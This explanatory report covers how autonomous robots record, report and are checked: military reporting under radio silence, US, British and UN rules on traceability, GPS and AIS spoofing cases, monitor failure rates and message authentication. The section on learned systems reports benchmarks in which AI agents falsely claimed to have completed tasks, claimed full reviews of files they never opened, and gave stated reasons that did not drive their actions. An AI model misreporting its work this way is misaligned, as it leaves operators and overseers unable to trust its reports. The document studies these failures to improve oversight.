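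A requirement to keep specific records does not depend on anyone foreseeing the fault. A robot that had to record its safety decisions would probably have stored its conclusion that the path was clear, along with evidence of its software version. An investigator could then rule out a recent software change and start to suspect the sensor. Records in a common format would also let an authority compare accidents at several sites and notice that the same lidar kept failing.

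However, a manufacturer can meet a duty to keep records even if nobody reads them before an accident. A robot could record shorter and shorter detection distances for months without its operators noticing. A fixed list of required readings can also omit the reading that matters, and it doesn't show that the robot was safe enough to deploy.

A nuclear company could add the logs the EU requires to its own safety case, as evidence that the robot will continue to meet its requirements. The company would have to name someone to review the logs, and it would have to set the detection distance at which that person must take the robot out of service.

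## What must military robots report when transmitting is dangerous?

Military robots can't safely report as freely as a nuclear company's robot, which can send every message that the safety case needs because nobody near the site is trying to find and destroy it. In a war zone, any transmission can reveal a robot's position. An enemy with receivers in two places can measure the signal's direction from each, and the two lines cross at the transmitter. The enemy can also jam the link by broadcasting noise on the same frequency. But commanders still need to know what an armed robot has done, and a court may need to know too if the robot has killed civilians.

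Jamming affects the receiver, so it can cut a link in one direction but not the other. A jammer close to the robot may block the operator's commands while the robot's reports still get through, leaving the operator able to monitor the weapon but not command it.

### Ways to report less

Commanders can order a robot to stay silent between agreed times. The robot can keep its receiver on, because listening is much harder to detect than transmitting, so an operator can still send an order to stop. But like the Arctic gliders, the robot can't confirm that the order arrived. A missing heartbeat during the silence doesn't indicate trouble either, so if a robot sinks one hour into a planned 12-hour silence, the operator has no reason to worry for another 11 hours.

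Short bursts allow more frequent reports but carry some risk of detection. On a radio that sends 2,400 bits per second (an assumed rate), the underwater fleet's 28-byte status report would take less than a tenth of a second. Sending one report an hour would put the robot on the air for about two seconds a day, while sending a heartbeat of the same size every 30 seconds would take about four and a half minutes a day. Varying the times makes the bursts harder to predict, and a narrow beam aimed at a satellite reaches fewer listeners, but neither measure rules out detection.

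Limits fixed before launch can replace some reports. Suppose a commander allows an armed boat to attack only warships, inside a square 10 nautical miles across, for six hours, and no more than twice. Without receiving any messages, the commander knows where and when an attack could happen, as long as the boat obeys its limits and knows its position. An enemy could lure the boat outside the square by feeding it false satellite-navigation signals (spoofing), while its software still calculates that it is inside. The commander also wouldn't know which ship the boat had attacked. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes this as a general feature of autonomous weapons, whose operators may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

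The full account is in the on-board record, which people can usually read only if the robot comes back. Some armed drones destroy themselves by flying into their targets, so they have to send any evidence before impact. Secrecy matters less at that moment because the attack is about to reveal the drone anyway. A still image of 307,200 bytes would take 17 minutes to send at 2,400 bits per second, but about 2.5 seconds at 1 megabit per second. A designer who wants evidence of what the drone took its target to be therefore needs a fast link for the last few seconds, in a place where jamming may be at its worst.

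### An hour without a satellite link

Operators can suddenly lose contact with a whole fleet even when no enemy is involved. During a US Navy test in August 2025, a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, left about two dozen uncrewed boats adrift off California and halted the test for almost an hour. Reuters reported this in April 2026 from internal Navy documents and an unnamed source, in an article republished as Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). The Navy and SpaceX did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

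The operators could not connect to the boats. They could reasonably suspect the shared link, since two dozen boats were unlikely to all break down at once, and they could have used each boat's last reported position. But they could not have learned over Starlink whether a boat had also lost its engine or hit something. Reuters does not describe what the boats recorded during the hour or whether anyone nearby could see them.

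A last known position is more useful if the boat's fallback is to stop. After an hour, a boat drifting at 1 knot could be anywhere within about 3 square nautical miles, compared with about 1,250 for a boat that kept going at 20 knots.

The Navy had already had trouble with Starlink in tests in April 2025. A safety report found that the network struggled when operators controlled several vehicles at once, and that radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat also had problems. A backup link therefore needs to be tested with the whole fleet using it. Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap, widely available service outweigh the risk of an outage. His argument is easier to accept for boats that stop safely during an outage than for armed boats, because nobody could cancel an armed boat's next attack.

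### What the US directive requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The department last reissued it on 25 January 2023, replacing a 2012 version. The directive binds the department and the armed forces but is not a statute. It does not cover mines or unarmed vehicles, so it sets no requirements for robots used only for scouting. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not apply to the CIA either, although the agency has played an active role in armed drone use.

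The directive requires a weapon's interface to give operators "transparent feedback on system status". It does not specify how often or what the feedback must contain, so it leaves open whether a report every 12 hours would be enough. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) called for "traceable" feedback instead. That word might have supported requiring status messages that investigators could follow afterwards, while "transparent" fits a display that the operator can understand at the time.

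The directive has no separate clause on lost communications, but two of its general rules apply. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by degraded communications, jamming and spoofing. This means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. If the link is jammed, it can't get that input, so it must end the attack. As long as the weapon stays within its limits, the directive doesn't require it to stop just because it has lost contact.

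Under the 2012 version, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lost communications were not allowed to attack targets an operator had not already selected. The current text drops this rule, but the change may matter little in practice because a weapon intended to choose its own targets whenever it loses contact now counts as autonomous. Such a weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before use.

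Some autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles are exempt from this review if operators supervise them and can step in before the weapons do unacceptable damage. A weapon under radio silence could hardly meet that condition. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The 2023 version of the directive added a requirement that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technologies and data sources used. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, connects the new wording with the spread of deep neural networks, which are often hard to explain. The requirement concerns the department's ability to examine its own systems and does not call for a log of each attack. The testing rules come a little closer to requiring one, because the department's testing director sets standards for collecting data from weapons in service.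 Engineers could use this data to find a fault, but the directive gives no court or outside investigator a right to see it.

### British rules on dependable AI

Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, covers AI throughout defence, including in robots and weapons. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024. Its first part is compulsory within the ministry and the armed forces but, like the American directive, it is policy rather than law.

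JSP 936 puts into practice the ethical principles for AI that the ministry adopted in 2022. One requires clear human responsibility for what a system does. Another requires that the relevant people appropriately understand the system and its outputs, and that designers build in the means for them to do so. For a drone under radio silence, that understanding would have to come mostly from training before launch and records afterwards. The project team would still have to work out from the mission when the drone should report and what it should log. The international code for uncrewed ships excludes warships, so it doesn't help naval teams with this.

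### Traceability in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block them.

In early 2025 the draft text still referred to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to Article 36 (2025), a British campaign group. By December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the government experts who conducted the talks, did not mention traceability. It instead required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have violated the law of war. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called for restoring the missing concepts because people need them to understand a weapon's effects.

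A duty to investigate an incident begins only when somebody learns of it. If a weapon attacks under radio silence and no witness comes forward, its own side may never open an investigation unless someone routinely reads the weapon's record. The December draft also called for limits on a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks, which would suit a weapon that isn't transmitting. But one of its options for ending a mission was self-destruction, which would probably destroy the recorder too. Self-deactivation, another option, would preserve it.

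The chair's draft of July 2026 restored traceability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the provision essential in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and linked it to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. States argued over the wording in September, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Mexico, Peru and Spain supported traceability. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" before the list of required qualities. The United Kingdom said that "traceable" usually means that people can reconstruct a system's development, data and decision logic, and does not generally refer to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision maker. It thought "explainable" alone would be clearer, but did not object to keeping the idea.

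Even under the British definition, a state might be able to reconstruct how engineers trained a model but still not know what the model detected on a particular night. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed a more specific sentence, saying that states should retain records, such as operational logs, sufficient to review how the weapons functioned. This would have preserved the substance of traceability even if states could not agree to use the word.

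The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair summarised the agreed elements at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, and measures on responsibility. He mentioned neither traceability nor logs, but he gave only a summary, so the final report may still include them. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from the day before adoption.

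The agreed elements are not a treaty. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not require anyone to share source code or training data.

The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two more years developing an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. Nearly 100 states had wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Seven countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, but Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the proposal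 failed to win consensus.

Russia argued at the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, according to a report carried by ThePrint. Supporters of new rules see a gap in accountability, because the law of war places duties on states and people, not on machines. Under existing law or a new treaty, a court would need evidence of what the weapon detected and what its commander had allowed, and a treaty would secure that evidence only if it required states to keep it.

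### Who may see the record

Armed forces have good reasons to keep a weapon's record secret. It can reveal how far the sensors reach, which routes the robot takes and what its software recognises as a target, all of which an enemy could use to evade or deceive it. But the force that holds the record may also be the one it incriminates. A compromise would be to release it in stages:

| Recipient | Information needed | Possible time of release |
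|---|---|---|
| Commander | Attacks made, weapons left and faults | At the next contact |
| Military investigators | The full record, orders and limits | After recovery |
| Court or independent inquiry | The same material for a disputed attack | On request, in closed session if necessary |
| Victims' families and the public | The time, place and findings | After the operation, without technical secrets |

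If the armed forces gave an outside body a hash of the record when the robot returned, a court could later check the record for changes without its contents becoming public in the meantime. None of the military policies or drafts described here requires this arrangement. The American directive concerns "relevant personnel", and the UN's December draft required only internal mechanisms. In the September debate, Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", and Ukraine argued that the duty to investigate is not only a domestic matter. Mozambique wanted each state to decide how to carry out that duty.

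Designers also have to plan for capture. A recorder that erases itself keeps its data from the enemy but also destroys the evidence. The robot could instead encrypt each entry with a public key, while the private key needed to read it stays at base. The enemy could not read the entries, but investigators still could if they recovered the recorder.

If an explosion destroys the robot, investigators still have its orders, its limits, a copy of its software and any messages it sent. These show what the commander allowed the robot to do, but may not show whether its software mistook a bus for an armoured vehicle or whether jamming played a part. Without the original sensor data, rerunning the software would show only what the robot might have done.

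A commander can reduce this loss by requiring the robot to send a short burst with every attack, giving the time, position, type of target and the rule that permitted the attack. If even that is too dangerous, the commander should record the decision to keep the robot silent and the reasons for it, so that an investigator at least knows whom to question.

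## When can a robot's report be believed?

A message that an armed robot sends with every attack helps an investigator only if it is accurate. The robot's estimate of its own state may be wrong, or someone may have falsified its inputs or messages. The software that writes the report may also have little connection with whatever caused the action. These problems need different checks, because a message can reach the operator unaltered and still contain a wrong reading.

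### A satellite that was wrong about its own spin

Controllers last heard from Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray astronomy satellite, on 28 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite* explains that a sensor had indicated the satellite was rotating at 21.7 degrees an hour when it was stable. The control system tried to counter the nonexistent rotation with Hitomi's reaction wheels, spinning devices that turn a spacecraft.

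A star tracker, which works out a spacecraft's orientation from the stars, could have exposed the error. After an hour, the two sensors' readings would have differed by 21.7 degrees. But the satellite lost its star tracker data, according to The Register (2016), and a misconfiguration caused problems even when the data was available.

### False positions at sea

In June 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin broadcast false GPS signals from a small device aboard the yacht *White Rose of Drachs*, with its owner's permission. The signals made the yacht appear to drift off its route, so the crew corrected its course and unknowingly steered it off the route. The chart on the bridge showed the yacht moving in a straight line even though its wake curved.

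A forger can also fake a ship's messages without touching its instruments. In June 2021, AIS position reports showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odesa towards the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but live webcams showed both ships still in port. AIS messages contain no proof of who sent them, so a receiver can't tell from the message alone whether a report is real or invented.

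### Learned systems that claim success

A robot run by a learned model can report that it has finished a task when it hasn't, even if its sensors work and its link is secure. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI agents on 30 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as finding a fake coin with a balance. The agents had to decide for themselves when they had finished, and separate software checked the physical outcome without telling them.

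When Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, failed a task, it claimed to have completed it 82.1% of the time. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so 70.9% of the time. Between a fifth and about a quarter of all their completion claims were false. The agents often already had evidence that they had failed. A judge model starting afresh, shown only the final images the agents had received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model that had made the claims. The agents had made most of these false claims without taking another look.

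*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate for the same combination of Codex and Astra, which falsely claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 27% or 34% of its failures, depending on the software that connected it to the simulated robot. The form of the report may explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks. *CodeActionBench* asked agents to mark success as true or false, while agents in RUIBench either declared completion or gave up. Some agents in *CodeActionBench* also ran out of time or tool calls before they could claim anything. But the tasks and tools differed too, so the comparison can't show which factor mattered most.

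Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested 20 mostly older models on 1,000 simulated household tasks. Each model saw only a camera view and had to finish with a report. The share of episodes that ended with a false report was 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 54.0% for GPT-5.4 and 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. In the ten models analysed most closely, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the model had made no progress.

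Some models made the opposite mistake of not reporting success. InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal in 399 episodes but ended 201 of them without reporting anything. An operator relying on it might send a second robot to do a job the first had already done.

All these rates come from simulations. Bai and colleagues also ran 650 episodes on a real robot arm, but did not measure the rate of false claims there. Both agents succeeded much less often on the arm than on the same tasks in simulation, which gave them more opportunities to make false claims.

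### What an alarm is worth

Even accurate monitoring software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a fault occurs in 1 of every 200 missions, that the robot reports 95% of faults, and that it raises a false alarm in 2% of sound missions. Over 20,000 missions, 100 would have a fault and the robot would report 95 of them. It would also raise 398 false alarms in the other 19,900 missions. The chance that an alarm means a real fault is therefore:

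*95 ÷ (95 + 398) = 0.19, or about 19%*

About four in five alarms are false because fault-free missions greatly outnumber faulty ones. An alarm is still useful because it raises the chance of a fault from 0.5% to 19%. If a recall costs £10,000 and would save a £1 million vehicle from a real fault, the operator should recall the robot, because the expected loss from ignoring the alarm is about £190,000.

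An "all well" report is much more reliable. The robot would send that report on 19,507 missions, and only 5 of those (about 1 in 3,900) would have a fault.

### When one failure disables the monitor too

That figure assumes the monitor keeps working when the function it watches fails, but the two may share a computer, sensor or power supply. If the shared part fails, the radio may keep sending the last "all well" it received. The table shows what happens if some faults disable the monitor in this way.

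| Share of faults that also disable the monitor | Faults missed out of 100 | How often "all well" hides a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 10% | 14.5 | 1 in 1,350 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 1 in 370 |
| All | 100 | 1 in 196 |

If one fault in ten disables the monitor, an "all well" report is almost three times as likely to be wrong as it would be if faults never disabled it. If every fault disables the monitor, the report is worthless, because the chance of a fault is still 1 in 200, which the operator would know without it.

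A counter that only the monitor can advance would show that the monitor had stopped, because the count would freeze. The counter would not reveal a broken sensor that the monitor shared with the function, since the monitor could keep running on the bad readings.

### A separate sensor

A second sensor can reveal a fault in the first, but if the two disagree, the operator may not know which to believe. A third can settle the disagreement. The designer also has to choose how many sensors must detect a fault before the robot raises an alarm. The table assumes that each sensor has the same error rates as the robot above and that the sensors' errors are independent.

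| Alarm rule | Faults reported out of 100 | False alarms in 19,900 sound missions | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95 | 398 | 19% |
| Either of two | 99.75 | 788 | 11% |
| Both of two | 90.25 | 8 | 92% |
| At least two of three | 99.3 | 24 | 81% |

Requiring two sensors to agree removes almost all false alarms but misses nearly twice as many faults as a single sensor. Using three improves both figures but adds mass and power.

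Independence is hard to achieve. Two identical cameras can both fail in murky water, and two satellite receivers on the yacht would both have accepted the false signals. A different kind of sensor is usually a better check. The yacht's crew, for example, could have compared the GPS position with radar bearings to the coast if the yacht was close enough.

### Plausibility limits

Software can also reject values that seem impossible, such as Schiaparelli's calculation that it was below ground while it was still falling. These checks need no extra hardware, but they can't catch a wrong value that looks reasonable, such as the rotation Hitomi wrongly detected, which was slower than that of a clock's hour hand.

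A limit can also reject a correct reading. In April 2023, HAKUTO-R M1, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace, crossed a crater's rim while descending to the Moon. According to Moon Monday, the lander's laser rangefinder correctly detected a jump of about 3 km in its height above the ground. The software treated the jump as an error because engineers had designed it to filter out abrupt changes that a hardware failure might cause.

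The lander then estimated that its altitude was zero when it was about 5 km up, according to ispace (2023). It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and probably fell the rest of the way. A robot should therefore report the readings it rejects as well as its estimate, because the estimate may be wrong if a sensor's readings keep differing from it.

### Checking rules while the robot runs

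In runtime verification, software checks a robot's behaviour against formal rules during the mission. An engineer might write this rule for the waste-store rover:

*whenever the rover reports that it has arrived at C, it is within half a metre of C and its speed is zero*

A tool turns the rule into a small program that reads the rover's messages and raises an alarm the first time they break the rule. The program doesn't depend on how the rover makes decisions, so it can check a learned model as easily as hand-written code.

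A rule about what a robot will do in the future needs a deadline so that a monitor can detect violations during the mission. For example, a monitor can check the rule "the rover returns to its charger within 30 minutes of a low-battery warning". If the rule is only "the rover eventually returns to its charger", the monitor can never show during the mission that the rover has broken it, because the rover might still return later.

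A monitor can't detect a problem that no rule covers. It can also miss a problem if its inputs are wrong. If the rover's position estimate is wrong, for example, the rover could stop in the wrong place, report that it had arrived and still satisfy the rule about C. The monitor needs a separate source of position data to catch this error.

### Authenticating messages

To authenticate a message, the robot uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from the message's contents. The receiver, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the tags. Without the key, an attacker can't produce the right tag for a forged or altered message except by luck. The message also needs a counter or a timestamp. Otherwise, an attacker could record a genuine "all well" and send it again after the robot has failed.

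If AIS supported authentication, it could have exposed the invented warship positions. It would not have revealed the yacht's false position, because the yacht would have sent it with a valid tag. To address that problem, navigation satellites have to authenticate their own signals. Europe's Galileo system has offered this to civilian users since 2025, but an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. Authenticating a robot's reports also fails if somebody captures the robot and extracts its key.

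Security rules may not require any of this. Luckcuck and Farrell noted in 2020 that the CCSDS security guidelines appeared to be unenforced and were not detailed enough for autonomous robots in space.

### Comparing the report with the result

The most direct way to check a robot's claim that it has finished a task is to examine what the task was supposed to change. If a robot reports that it has closed a valve, a flow meter downstream can show whether the flow has stopped. This check works whether the robot was mistaken, deceived or poorly designed, but the change may be impossible to observe, or visible only after the operator has acted on the report.

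A check on a robot's report has to cover the whole task, not only each step. A robot can place every domino without dropping one and still leave them too far apart to knock each other over. When Bai and colleagues added software that reported whether each grasp or placement had worked, agents still falsely claimed completion in 13 of 16 failures, compared with 14 of 16 without it.

Asking another language model to read a robot's report is a weak way to check it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that software agents falsely reported success at rates from 13% to 89%, depending on the model. Language models that judged the agents' work relied on the same signs of completion that made the false reports convincing.

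A count of what a robot checked can be more reliable than its own report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. A log of opened files would have revealed the omission. For the waste-store rover, the equivalent is a time-stamped radiation reading from every waypoint.

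### Does the stated reason match the cause?

An explanation can sound sensible and still have nothing to do with the robot's decision. Researchers test for this by changing the stated reason, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the action changes. For the waste-store rover, engineers could replay the detour with the same sensor data but delete the belief that there was an obstacle. If the rover still abandoned waypoint B, the obstacle was probably not the reason.

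Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, applied this test to four models that write a reason before choosing a car's path. Since any new wording might disturb a model, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

*effect of the reason = change in path after altering its meaning − change in path after rewording it*

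For two models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reason or replacing it with meaningless filler changed the path 15.65% as much, on average, as blanking out the camera images. Changing the reason's meaning had only 3.26% as much effect. The choice of path depended on having some text first, but the content of that text mattered little. Content mattered more for Alpamayo-1.5, with effects 14% to 19% as large as that of blanking out the images.

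The researchers also checked whether the cars went in the direction stated in the models' output. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes in one data set, but Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155, which is no better than a coin toss. The researchers checked only which side of its initial line of travel the car ended up on, so a bend in the road could hide a small move in the stated direction.

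AutoVLA's results show that a stated reason can agree with an action without causing it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) make the same point formally in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*. A faithful explanation must be consistent with the action, but a consistent explanation may still be a justification the model produced alongside a decision made in some other way. A reviewer who only compares explanations with actions will therefore miss some false explanations.

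In other models, the stated reasoning does affect the robot's actions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm an instruction that named the wrong object. When they also replaced the arm's reasoning with the text it would have written for the correct instruction, its success rate rose by 47.8 percentage points. The rate was still 38 points below normal, so the reasoning only partly determined what the arm did. The researchers chose tasks in which the camera image alone could not show the goal, and reasoning may matter less when the image can show it.

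Results from a few scenes can mislead. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that contradictory reasons did not change Alpamayo-1.5's path, but it tested only one scene. Manalu and colleagues averaged over many scenes and found an effect.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a different test, which forces a robot to act after only part of its reasoning. If the robot takes the same action it would have taken after all its reasoning, the remaining steps probably had little influence. Engineers can run both kinds of test before a mission, but they have to repeat them after changing the model.

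### Planned faults

Engineers can test the reporting system as a whole by causing faults on purpose. They can freeze a sensor reading, replay an old message, or give the robot an impossible task and see whether it reports failure. They can also cut power to one circuit board to see whether a function and its monitor fail together. Deep Space 1's team never fully tested the spacecraft's urgent tone this way.

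The error rates assumed earlier would take many trials to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that a robot reports at least 95% of faults, engineers would need to cause 59 independent faults and see the robot report every one. To show that it raises false alarms in no more than 2% of fault-free missions, they would need 149 fault-free missions without a false alarm. These results would apply only to the kinds of fault and the conditions they tested, so they would not cover faults the engineers hadn't anticipated.

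### What the checks cost

A monitor that runs on the robot's existing computer adds no mass, but it can fail when that computer fails. A separate monitor that used 5 watts would shorten the range of a large vehicle like Autosub2, which used about 900 watts, by less than 1%. On a small rover that uses 50 watts, it would cut the working time by 9%.

The main drawback of authentication is that it uses bandwidth. The table shows the time needed to send tags of different lengths, and the average time a forger making one random guess a second would need to get a false message accepted.

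| Tag length | Time at 80 bits per second | Time at 1 bit per second | Average time to a successful forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.2 seconds | 16 seconds | 18 hours |
| 32 bits | 0.4 seconds | 32 seconds | 136 years |
| 128 bits | 1.6 seconds | 2 minutes 8 seconds | Far longer than any mission |

A 32-bit authentication tag would lengthen JANUS's 64-bit packet by half. On the slowest links, a 16-bit tag may be enough because a forger can't send guesses quickly over them.

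Evidence of a physical result can be much larger. At 80 bits per second, a 307,200-byte image would take eight and a half hours to send. A 1,024-byte crop showing only the valve handle would take less than two minutes, and a two-byte flow reading would take a fifth of a second. The flow reading may also be the most convincing evidence, since a photograph of a closed handle doesn't prove that the flow has stopped.

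If the budget allows only one improvement, separating the monitor from the systems it checks may be better than making it more accurate. In the example where 10% of faults also disable the monitor, the robot misses 14.5 faults out of 100. Raising the monitor's detection rate from 95% to 99% would reduce that to 10.9. If a shared power supply is the reason those faults disable the monitor, giving the monitor its own supply would reduce it to 5.
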